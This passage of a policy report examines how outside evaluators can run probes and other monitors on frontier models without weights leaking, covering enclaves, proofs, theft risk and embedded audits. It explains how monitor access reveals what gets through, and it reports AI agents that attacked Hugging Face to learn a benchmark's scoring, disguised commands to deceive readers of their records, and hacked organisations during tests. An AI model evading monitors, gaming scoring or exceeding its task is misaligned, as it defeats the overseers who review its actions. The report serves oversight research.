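Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model for free, remove its safeguards through further training, and pass it on. Rival companies, criminals and governments could all gain. Nobody can recall a file once others have copied it, so the loss is permanent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recount how Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including the weights, then appeared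 on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Custody of the weights is the level of access that directly exposes an exact copy of the model. An evaluator can read activations over a restricted connection to the developer's machines without being able to open the weights file. A finished verbaliser is a near-copy of the model, so it needs the same protection as the weights.

Ordinary customers can make a rough imitation of a model by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models through large numbers of automated queries. Refusing evaluators access to activations doesn't prevent distillation.

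### Architecture and training methods

Rival developers would gain most from learning how a company designs and trains its models. A leak of this information cannot be undone, but the information loses value as methods improve and competitors make the same discoveries.

Outsiders can get some of this information with much less access than a probe needs. Charnock and colleagues warn that word probabilities can reveal details such as the size of a model's internal lists. Researchers have reconstructed part of a commercial model from its outputs, and activations and gradients could let outsiders reconstruct more, possibly including some of the weights. An evaluator who accepts word probabilities instead of activations therefore still gets sensitive information.

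Knowing the length of the activations and which layer they come from would not by itself let a rival build the model. The more valuable secrets are probably in documents, code and training data. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of this kind of reconstruction as high for access to training data and medium for reading a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company worried about its trade secrets could give evaluators deeper access to the model but less information about how it was made. This seems a sensible compromise for probes, as long as the evaluator still learns enough to choose layers and build good training examples.

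### User data

The risk to users depends more on which texts the auditor studies than on the level of access. An auditor who writes all the test prompts does not need to see any customer's words, but one who monitors live use or replays old conversations may see medical questions, legal problems or a company's unpublished code. Blackmailers, business rivals and governments could use this material, and the people concerned cannot make it private again.

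Even if outsiders receive only the activations and not the text, a verbaliser, which translates activations into words, could recover some of a private conversation's content. Access agreements should therefore treat activations as user data. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommends standard research precautions, such as collecting less data and obscuring sensitive details before storing it.

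### Knowledge of the monitors

People who want to misuse a model would benefit from knowing what sets off its monitors. Giving an evaluator only monitor scores reveals little about the weights, but this level of access carries the greatest risk of revealing what the monitors miss, because someone who can score any text can learn by trial and error what gets through. A leaked probe is less useful to someone without the model's activations. Leaked documents about the monitor may be worse, as they can show which kinds of misuse its makers did not consider. Charnock and colleagues include alarm thresholds and collections of adversarial prompts among the materials that could help an attacker.

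The developer can repair much of this damage by refitting the probe on new examples and changing its threshold, but that takes time, and the new probe may miss the same cases.

Auditors also have secrets to protect, because a developer that knows exactly what an auditor's probe detects could train the model until the probe stops raising alarms, without removing the behaviour it was meant to detect. This could happen by accident if the developer used the probe's scores in training. An auditor therefore has reason to keep some of its probes secret from the developer, which is difficult when the probes have to run on the developer's machines.

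### How specialists rate the risks

Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops in late 2025 and on the views of 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and elsewhere. Google supported the project. The framework has seven categories of security risk and treats "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible result of them. For each type of access, Hurel and colleagues rated how much it would help an attacker or contribute to an accident. These are the ratings for the three types that matter most for monitors:

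| Risk | Queries and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model, including by distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of its methods | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Manipulation of the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
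| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts its permission | Medium | Not rated | High |

A "high" rating means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only slightly or indirectly. The ratings do not estimate how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say that some of the threats are still hypothetical. They considered only private evaluators and independent researchers, so the ratings may not apply to regulators.

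Hurel and colleagues put reading activations and reading weights in the same row of their matrix. The theft they describe there, rated high in the middle column, is the direct copying of weights. That risk is serious when an evaluator can open the weights file, but much smaller when the evaluator only receives activations from a few layers through a controlled connection, which is all that most probes need. A developer could not fairly cite this rating as a reason to refuse such a connection.

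Hurel and colleagues consider write access the most dangerous type overall, because someone could use it to disable safeguards or plant hidden behaviour that affects every later user. Write access includes both steering and fine-tuning. But later users are at risk only if the altered model is deployed. An evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, and steering does not change the weights. The greater worry with these tests is that the evaluator may produce a version of the model with weaker safeguards, which would be especially harmful if stolen.

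In Charnock and colleagues' qualitative ranking, black-box access allows strong security, grey-box access brings more significant risks, and white-box access brings the most. They still consider grey-box access, which includes word probabilities and fine-tuning, unlikely to pose significant security risks. They expect controlled connections or work on the developer's premises to reduce the risks of white-box access. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so their assessment rests on laboratory research and experience in other industries. The lack of known leaks from white-box audits at that time is therefore not evidence that such audits are safe.

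An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. A malicious evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safeguards, for example to prepare a cyberattack. Restricting access to the weights prevents neither of these.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a US research institute, describes five levels of security for protecting weights. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal groups and many insiders, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The scale applies to each place that holds a copy of the weights. If a developer's data centre reaches level four and an evaluator's office reaches level two, a thief needs to defeat only level two.

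### What trade-secret law protects

A developer can generally show a trade secret to an auditor without losing legal protection, as long as the auditor has a duty of confidentiality. Under both the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Companies routinely share secrets with employees, suppliers and lawyers who have a duty of confidentiality, and those secrets stay protected. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data that a company had given to a regulator, the US Supreme Court said that an owner loses its rights by disclosing a secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential.

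What counts as reasonable protection depends on the circumstances. For an audit, it would normally include a signed confidentiality agreement, a limit on who sees the material, and a duty to return or destroy it. Hurel and colleagues recommend clauses on intellectual property and data destruction, and a ban on collecting the model's outputs to imitate it.

The agreement should also cover what the auditor works out without being told. US law generally allows people to discover a secret by taking apart a product they obtained lawfully. An auditor who inferred a model's design from its activations could argue that the same rule applied, unless the contract prohibited such inferences or made them confidential.

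The law deters rivals much better than it protects the weights from thieves. A court can award damages or order a company to stop using a stolen method, but it cannot make published weights secret again, and it has little power over a foreign intelligence service. Trade-secret law is therefore a weak reason to refuse an auditor who will sign a good agreement, but the agreement alone does not justify giving the auditor a copy of the model.

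### How much risk do evaluators add?

Some of a developer's own staff can already reach the weights, so the risk from outside evaluators should be measured by how much they add to the existing risk. In an invented example, 300 cleared employees have access to the weights, and six evaluators join them on the same machines. Each person is equally likely to steal the weights or let someone else steal them. Adding the evaluators raises insider exposure by 2%, from 300 people to 306. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one leak rises from 2.96% to 3.01%.

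Evaluators may be riskier than employees if they carry their own devices, work for several companies or have had weaker background checks. If each evaluator were five times as risky as an employee, insider exposure would rise by 10%. But an evaluator who can read activations and cannot open the weights file may add much less risk than an employee with full access. Ten groups of six evaluators, each with full access, would raise insider exposure by 20% even if every evaluator were as trustworthy as the staff.

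The calculation also covers only the loss of the weights. Evaluators may add more to the risk that training methods spread, because they see the work of several developers. Employees who leave for a rival also carry such knowledge, though.

This reasoning no longer holds if an evaluator keeps a second copy of the weights at its own site, because thieves then have another target. Suppose hackers also have a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer's machines. Adding the insider risk brings the yearly chance of a loss to about 4.9%. It stays at about 5% if the six evaluators work on those machines. If they instead keep a copy at a second site that is equally well defended against hackers, it rises to about 6.9%, an increase of 40%. If hackers have a 6% chance each year of getting into the second site, the total is about 10.7%, more than double the original 4.9%.

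These numbers are based on the assumption that the risks at the two sites are independent, but a determined thief can look for the weaker site. The second site also needs its own administrators, backups and repairs, so more than six people may be able to reach the copy. The same problem would arise if a public authority kept a copy, and government systems can be breached too, as a US bank regulator's email was.

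A second site also has to keep the model itself from getting out. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had hacked real organisations during the company's own tests (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). An evaluator running such a model on its own machines would have to isolate it better than Anthropic did.

### Leaks and break-ins in 2025 and 2026

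The known incidents at AI companies mostly involve employees, suppliers and ordinary business software. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the data centres where Google trains its AI. That July, Business Insider reported that a contractor had left a folder publicly accessible that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues describe both cases and note that there was no evidence that anyone used the folder maliciously.

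In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of trying to record private conversations at the company. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company had found an audio recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a conference room television. The company then installed a camera, which the FBI says filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The criminal complaint states that the engineer had no permission to use the room. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

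If the accusation is true, the engineer wanted to know what people said about the technology, and a recorder in a meeting room could capture that without any access to a model. An evaluator on the premises might hear similar conversations, so companies need to control which rooms and meetings evaluators can enter as well as which computers they can use.

Later that month, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT, and that Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems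 but said it never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

Anthropic said Cathedral overstated what its findings meant for national security and did not disclose all of its testing, but Cathedral said it kept its access to data to a minimum. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's. If so, the incident is some evidence that Anthropic defends its own software better than the products it buys. The messages and transcripts could still have revealed research secrets, so protecting the weights well does not prevent the other losses.

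None of these incidents came through a model evaluator. Cathedral's staff were outsiders, but they were looking for security flaws and did not have an evaluator's access to a model. The closest case is the 2023 LLaMA leak, which happened after Meta gave copies of the model to approved researchers. But Hurel and colleagues point out that companies disclose few incidents involving frontier models, so a leak through an evaluator could have gone unreported.

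### Caution and secrecy

Developers have strong reasons to be cautious. A theft of weights can't be undone, and if the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. A very small increase in the chance of such a theft could outweigh a modest improvement in testing. In the probe experiments, access to activations sometimes improved detection by only a point or two over a good text monitor.

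The evaluators may also be easier to attack than the developer. Most are small organisations, and an intelligence service could identify their staff from published reports. A thief could then use an evaluator's login without the evaluator doing anything wrong. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar attack in August 2025, when hackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to take large amounts of those companies' data. The most useful tests often need the most dangerous version of a model, without its usual safeguards. Once one evaluator has access, others can reasonably ask for the same, so a developer has to consider the total risk from all of them.

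The main reply is that secrecy also protects companies from scrutiny. The same confidentiality rule can hide a training method from a rival and a dangerous fault from the public. Even sympathetic writers can confuse these two uses of secrecy. Charnock and colleagues include, in their discussion of security risks, the damage to a company's reputation if its model's worrying behaviour became public. That would harm the company, but exposing such behaviour is one of the main purposes of an audit, so it should not count as a reason to refuse one.

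Some companies embrace transparency while others allow almost no outside access to unreleased models, according to research cited by Hurel and colleagues. Differences in security may explain some of this variation. But leading developers have similar secrets and face similar thieves, so their willingness to accept criticism probably explains part of it too. RUSI's framework summary recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, even though Google supported the project.

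A high risk of theft can also be a reason for deeper testing. ARC, the research centre whose evaluation team became METR, argued in a comment quoted by NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate what a malicious actor could do with stolen weights. A developer that believes a capable state may eventually steal its model needs to know how much harm the model could do without safeguards, and an auditor limited to the public product cannot find that out.

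The developers' argument is convincing against giving evaluators their own copies of the weights, at least until the evaluators' security matches the developer's. It is much weaker against letting a few vetted evaluators run probes on the developer's machines with test prompts they wrote themselves. The weights then stay on those machines, the prompts contain no customer data, and a contract can cover what the evaluators learn about the model's design. A developer that still refuses should say which remaining loss it fears and why it trusts its own staff and suppliers with the same information.

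## Can an outsider run a monitor without holding a copy of the weights?

An outsider can run a monitor without holding the weights if the computation runs on the developer's machines, or on a protected machine that neither side can look into. This is a form of structured access, which Shevlane (2022) described in *Structured Access*. The developer keeps its software on its own servers and lets others use it remotely, under rules it can enforce. Shevlane mainly wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Bucknall and Trager later considered what outside researchers need, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites them for the view that commercial interfaces offer too little depth and flexibility for much of their research.

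There are five main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can compute | What leaves the developer's building | Whom one must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at the evaluator's site | Anything | The weights | The evaluator and everyone who can reach its machines | The evaluator's own hardware and security |
| Locked room at the developer | Almost anything the developer's systems allow | Checked results, and what people remember | The developer to supply the right model, the evaluator to keep secrets | Travel, supervision and staff time |
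| Remote interface for code | Programs that the developer accepts | Scores or other limited results | The developer to run the code as sent | Building the interface and checking the code |
| Secure enclave | Programs that both sides approve | Agreed results, and encrypted weights if the enclave is elsewhere | The chip maker, the cloud company and the approved software | About 1% to 40% in speed, plus time for approvals |
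| Cryptographic proof | One exactly specified computation | The result and its proof | The mathematics and the software that checks it | Roughly 40 to 50 times the computing |

### How much data a monitor produces

Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer computes 10,000 activations per token, of two bytes each. One token then produces 80 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.6 million bytes of activations, or 1.6 megabytes. An audit of a million tokens, about as much text as seven or eight novels, produces 1.6 terabytes. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the weights take up only 1 terabyte.

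Sending activations to an outside evaluator creates a security problem as well as a storage problem. Developers can make the weights harder to steal by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. A limit high enough to let 1.6 terabytes of activations out would also let a thief copy the whole model.

Few monitors need all of this data. A probe that reads one layer uses 20 kilobytes per token, or 20 gigabytes for the audit. If the probe runs beside the model and releases one two-byte score per token, the audit's output is 2 megabytes, 1/800,000 the size of the full activations. Someone who tried to smuggle out the weights in place of the scores would need 500 billion tokens, or half a million audits of this size. Limiting output protects small secrets much less, since a confidential document easily fits in 2 megabytes.

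### A copy or a locked room

An evaluator with its own copy of the weights needs a lot of hardware. Just holding a trillion one-byte weights would take six of NVIDIA's B200 chips, which have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, and processing text would take more memory.

It is unclear how often outsiders have received copies of the weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) state that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for work such as probing and steering, but name no cases. They say this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. They know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model to keep the evaluator's test questions secret.

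An evaluator could also hold a locked copy. The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard proposed by the company OPAQUE, would tie weights to approved hardware, so a stolen file should be useless on other machines. But *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

In a locked room, the evaluator's staff work at the developer's site on the developer's machines. A clean room can be the virtual equivalent, an isolated set of servers. Evaluators' tools are checked before they enter, and only reviewed results may leave. Evaluators can fit a probe, see what triggers it, change some activations and try again, all at the machines' normal speed. The 2026 pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outsiders under broadly similar arrangements.

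The main weakness of the locked room is that the developer controls everything in it. The developer can watch the evaluator build a probe, so the probe cannot stay secret. The evaluator also has to trust the developer about which model is running. These limits may be acceptable in a cooperative audit, but they make the locked room a poor way to investigate a developer that might be cheating.

### A remote interface for code

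A remote interface lets the evaluator send a program to the developer's server, with instructions such as "run these 500 texts, take the activations at layer 40, multiply them by this list of numbers and return the scores". The server checks the program, runs it as the model processes the texts, and returns only the values that the program specifies and the rules allow.

Researchers already study the internals of open-weight models without holding a copy of the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service based at Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared machines. Users write their experiments with NNsight, a software library that can read or replace activations. The service has hosted Llama 3.1 405B, which is too large for most university laboratories. This shows the method works at fairly large scale, but the service has no secret weights to protect.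 Its users can also check its results against their own copy of a model, which an auditor of a closed model cannot do.

A developer of a closed model would have to stop the submitted programs from copying out weights. Trask and colleagues propose one method for code that its owner wants to keep private, in which the hidden parts may call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the machine. A linear probe would easily meet this restriction, since it needs only multiplication, addition and a sigmoid. But a program could still put weights in its approved output, so the developer also has to limit the output's size and the number of runs.

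Apollo Research was still asking developers for steerable interfaces of this kind in May 2026, which suggests that outsiders did not generally have them. Such an interface would suit an evaluator who trusts the developer to run the code honestly but cannot station staff at the developer's offices for weeks.

### How an enclave keeps two secrets

A secure enclave can hide the probe from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

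Before sending anything, each side asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed list of hashes of the software inside it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Each request includes a new random number so that nobody can answer with an old attestation. Each side then compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If everything matches, the developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its prompts or probe, both encrypted. The enclave runs the code that both sides have approved, releases the result and shuts down.

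*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a first trial in 2024 by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. The trial ran GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows from a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the remaining time preparing and approving the computation.

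*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a 2026 trial that used real secrets, in which outsiders tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, reserved from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined provided the software that handled the approvals, and the model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud.

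Isaac and colleagues say that Google cannot see the evaluators' prompts. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or OpenMined, are more guarded in their technical report. Google's engineers found it too difficult to run the model with only open-source components, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Outsiders could not rebuild some of the system software to confirm its hash. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

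These gaps matter because an enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against them. In this trial, Google was the cloud company, owned the model, and verified the attestation. The arrangement protects well against test questions accidentally leaking into training data, which was its main purpose. An auditor who suspected Google of deliberate cheating would need a different cloud company and an independent verifier.

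The trial also involved only prompts and answers, so nobody has yet shown that a probe can run on a frontier model in an enclave. It probably can, but the developer's software for running the model would have to pass activations to the probe, and Google could not open such software to inspection.

### What enclaves cost, and where they fail

The slowdown depends mostly on the software. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two open models at Mozilla. With the protection off, one chip produced 17.7% more tokens per second on the smaller model and 21.1% more on the larger one. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of only 1% to 3% on newer chips with well-tuned software, and 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai,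 a confidential computing company, but they compared both modes on the same machine and published the unfavourable figures too.

Their measurements suggest that a simple probe would add little computing time in an enclave. Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending instructions to the chip one at a time, since each takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. A fixed probe adds only a few instructions, which the software can bundle with the model's own. In a synthetic test, a step with bundled instructions took 1.04 times as long with protection on as without it, while a step with separate instructions took 2.41 times as long. A researcher who keeps changing the experiment would more often have to send instructions separately.

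Model size is less of an obstacle than it was. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a trillion weights. Asad and Grunseid ran a model with 397 billion weights on eight B200s in one protected machine, with nearly 1.5 terabytes of memory in total. Data leaves each chip at about 10 gigabytes per second, so exporting all 1.6 terabytes of activations from the hypothetical audit through one chip would take less than three minutes. The practical reason to export scores instead is to reduce the risk of leaks. Larger clusters would add another risk, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design.

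An enclave is only as trustworthy as its chip and software. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the chip's protection. A developer that hosts the enclave in its own data centre is in the best position to carry out such an attack, so an evaluator should prefer a neutral site.

Checking the software is also a lot of work. NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing users' data in protected machines, and the review still excluded the confidential computing platform based on AMD's chips. Few evaluation groups could do this much work for every developer they work with. They could share the work, and public standards would help. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind, partly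 to develop voluntary standards.

### Proof by mathematics

A developer can run everything itself and use a cryptographic proof to show an outside evaluator that it ran a stated computation. It first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights. It then runs the model on a prompt and proves that the committed weights give the resulting output. The evaluator can check the proof without having the weights. Unlike with an enclave, the developer sees the prompts and would see any probe whose scores it had to prove.

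Such proofs used to be far too slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-weight model Llama 2. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, a million-token audit would take a little over six hours and cost about $16. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, which is acceptable for an audit but much too slow for monitoring every live request.

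Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. Other systems keep the weights hidden. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does this while proving that a model gives a stated result on a test, for models of up to 13 billion weights. A 512-token test text took between 16 and 131 seconds, depending on the model. Solberg also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100, in passages of 1,024 tokens, so a million tokens would take about two and a half hours.

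That brings proofs fairly close to frontier scale, but they apply to a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary with the order of operations. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both Sable and FlashProve convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of one model picked a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, although its versions of two other models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

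A probe fitted to the original model might therefore score the converted one differently, and the evaluator would have to check whether it does. Neither system includes a probe. Adding one should be easy, since w·h takes very little computation compared with the rest, but the evaluator would have to finalize the probe before the proof began.

### Is it the right model, and are the activations real?

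A good monitor is useless if it runs on the wrong model. A developer could supply an outdated version by mistake, or deliberately supply one that behaves better than the version it sells. The simplest safeguard is to record a hash of the weights during the audit and compare it with the hash of the model in use. But if the developer calculates both hashes, the evaluator has to trust that the developer used the right files.

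Hardware attestation can close much of this gap. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which an enclave hashes the weights, the audit code and the test data, then signs a statement that links them to the result. The statement goes into a public log. Another enclave later runs the model for customers, and starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Every reply comes with a signed statement showing that it came from the audited model.

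The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B on CPUs because the enclaves did not support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues give a factor of 21.7, which matches the cost of CPUs without an enclave. The newer GPU tests suggest that most of this overhead is gone.

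The model also had to be compressed to fit, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The system can prove that the compressed version came from the original, but not that a safety result for one holds for the other. The same problem arises in ordinary use, because developers may serve one model in several compressed forms, each with its own hash, and a hash mismatch shows only that two files differ, not whether the difference matters.

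Two deployments with the same weights can still behave differently if the developer gives them different hidden instructions, filters or settings, so the attestation has to cover these as well. The attestation also describes only the machines that produce it, and a developer could send some customers to other machines running another model. Customers would notice only if they or their software checked the attestation with each reply.

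Some of the equipment an outsider would need may be built for other purposes. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI is testing "private inference", in which a customer's prompt goes to an enclave that the provider cannot read. Public logs could let auditors check afterwards which code ran on a given day. As a warning, Miller describes a security researcher who planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited for someone to use them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many providers, then cut off three of them, apparently including one that uses only enclaves. This does not show that anyone broke an enclave, since a prompt can leak before it reaches one.

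Evaluators who receive activations without an enclave or a full proof can verify them with random spot checks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer commits to all the activations from a run before it knows which ones the evaluator will ask about. The evaluator then picks random paths through the network. For each path, the developer reveals the activations and the weights that connect them, and the evaluator recalculates that part. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for the same Llama 2 model, and checking took about 12 milliseconds. Every check reveals some weights, so a developer would want to limit the number of checks.

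Spot checks catch large frauds much better than small ones. If a developer has falsified a fraction f of the items and the evaluator checks k of them at random, the chance of missing the fraud is (1 − f)^k. With 1% of items falsified, 100 checks miss the fraud 37% of the time, and 460 checks miss it about 1% of the time. If only one item in a million is false, even 1,000 checks have a 0.1% chance of finding it. Changing a few activations at the layer a probe reads could lower its score, so the evaluator should aim some checks at that layer.

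A less demanding check is to rerun a random sample of the recorded texts under supervision. The new activations will rarely match the old ones exactly, because of the rounding described above, so the evaluator has to accept small differences. Software that always performs the operations in the same order reduces these differences. But a rerun only shows that the recorded activations came from the model used in the rerun, so the evaluator still needs a hash or an attestation to show that this is the deployed model.

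### Which monitors survive the restrictions?

Fixed linear probes work almost as well under any of these arrangements as they do with a copy of the weights, because the code takes a few lines and the output is one score. Asking the model a set question and comparing the probabilities of two answers works just as well.

Fitting a new probe is harder, but it does not require exporting all the activations. The probes in *Telling FIBS* used 163,016 transcripts and six layers. If each transcript had 1,000 tokens, the invented model would produce about 260 terabytes of activations. Keeping only one list for each of the six layers per transcript would reduce this to about 20 gigabytes. If the probe is also fitted where the model runs, the evaluator needs to take away only the finished probe, about 120 kilobytes. Exporting less means the evaluator has to find mistakes without seeing most of the data.

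Verbalisers are harder for an outsider to run than probes, because a trained verbaliser has to stay on protected machines and needs far more computing power. Its output is also text, which can reveal more than a probe's score. A developer might reasonably allow descriptions of activations from the evaluator's own prompts but not from customers' conversations.

Enclaves hinder open-ended exploration more than other kinds of work, and a locked room is much better for it. A researcher who notices something odd wants to try another layer, another prompt or another change to the activations, and each result suggests the next experiment. If each experiment took 28 minutes to prepare and approve, as in the 2024 trial, preparing and approving 50 of them would take more than 23 hours. Charnock and colleagues treat the time allowed for an evaluation as a separate part of access, and slow approvals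 can use up most of that time. The two sides could approve a whole family of experiments in advance, such as any linear probe on any layer, but a family broad enough for real exploration would also be harder to check for leaks. Enclaves also disable some of the tools programmers use to see what a chip is doing, because those tools could expose protected data.

Fine-tuning is possible in an enclave, and Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight chips took only 10% to 13% longer there. But fine-tuning produces new weights with a new hash, so the attestation has to record which model they came from. The evaluator may also want to keep its training data secret, and then the developer cannot tell whether the altered model has changed slightly or lost all its safeguards. The approved code should therefore delete the altered weights when the test ends and release only the results.

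## What have developers let evaluators do inside their companies?

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, using its equipment and some of its internal records. So far the evaluators have learned most from documents, statistics, interviews and the text that models write. Only one of the announced arrangements, Goodfire's with OpenAI, is clearly about reading a model's internal states.

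### From remote tests to working on site

Most outside evaluators still test models remotely. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days to send the model prompts and read its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

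Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model in this way is not enough. A model can do serious harm while its developer uses it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the developer's procedures and monitors as much as on the model, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Access to activations would help mainly with the last problem. Addressing the first two would require earlier access and a view of how the company works.

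The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at GovAI, an AI policy research institute. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This result is a good argument for such visits, though it also suggests that the system had not had much hostile testing before.

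### The Hugging Face inquiry

The second embedded assessment followed an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software store. Some 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scoring worked.

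OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents had done. The result was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers originally had two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then asked them back twice, first to answer questions about how it had assembled the data and later to give them a more complete set of transcripts, for a total of six days.

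OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. The researchers had seven questions, including what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, and why they joined an attack they recognised as outside their task. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

The main evidence was more than 70,000 messages and files, plus about 1,300 extremely long transcripts with raw chains of thought. To finish the transcripts in six days, each of the three researchers would have had to read about 72 a day. They instead handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warn were often unreliable. A longer visit or a larger team would have reduced this problem without deeper access to the model.

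Charnock and colleagues also point out that the researchers could not query the main model involved. This ruled out any internal-state monitor. The researchers could read the reasons that agents wrote down but could not look for reasons the agents left out.

That gap was a practical problem here because the agents had worked to deceive whoever read their records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent successfully disguised at least one command as another. All the cases they saw were small in scale. A probe might have shown which agents were trying to deceive, but nobody has tested one on this incident.

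### The September promises

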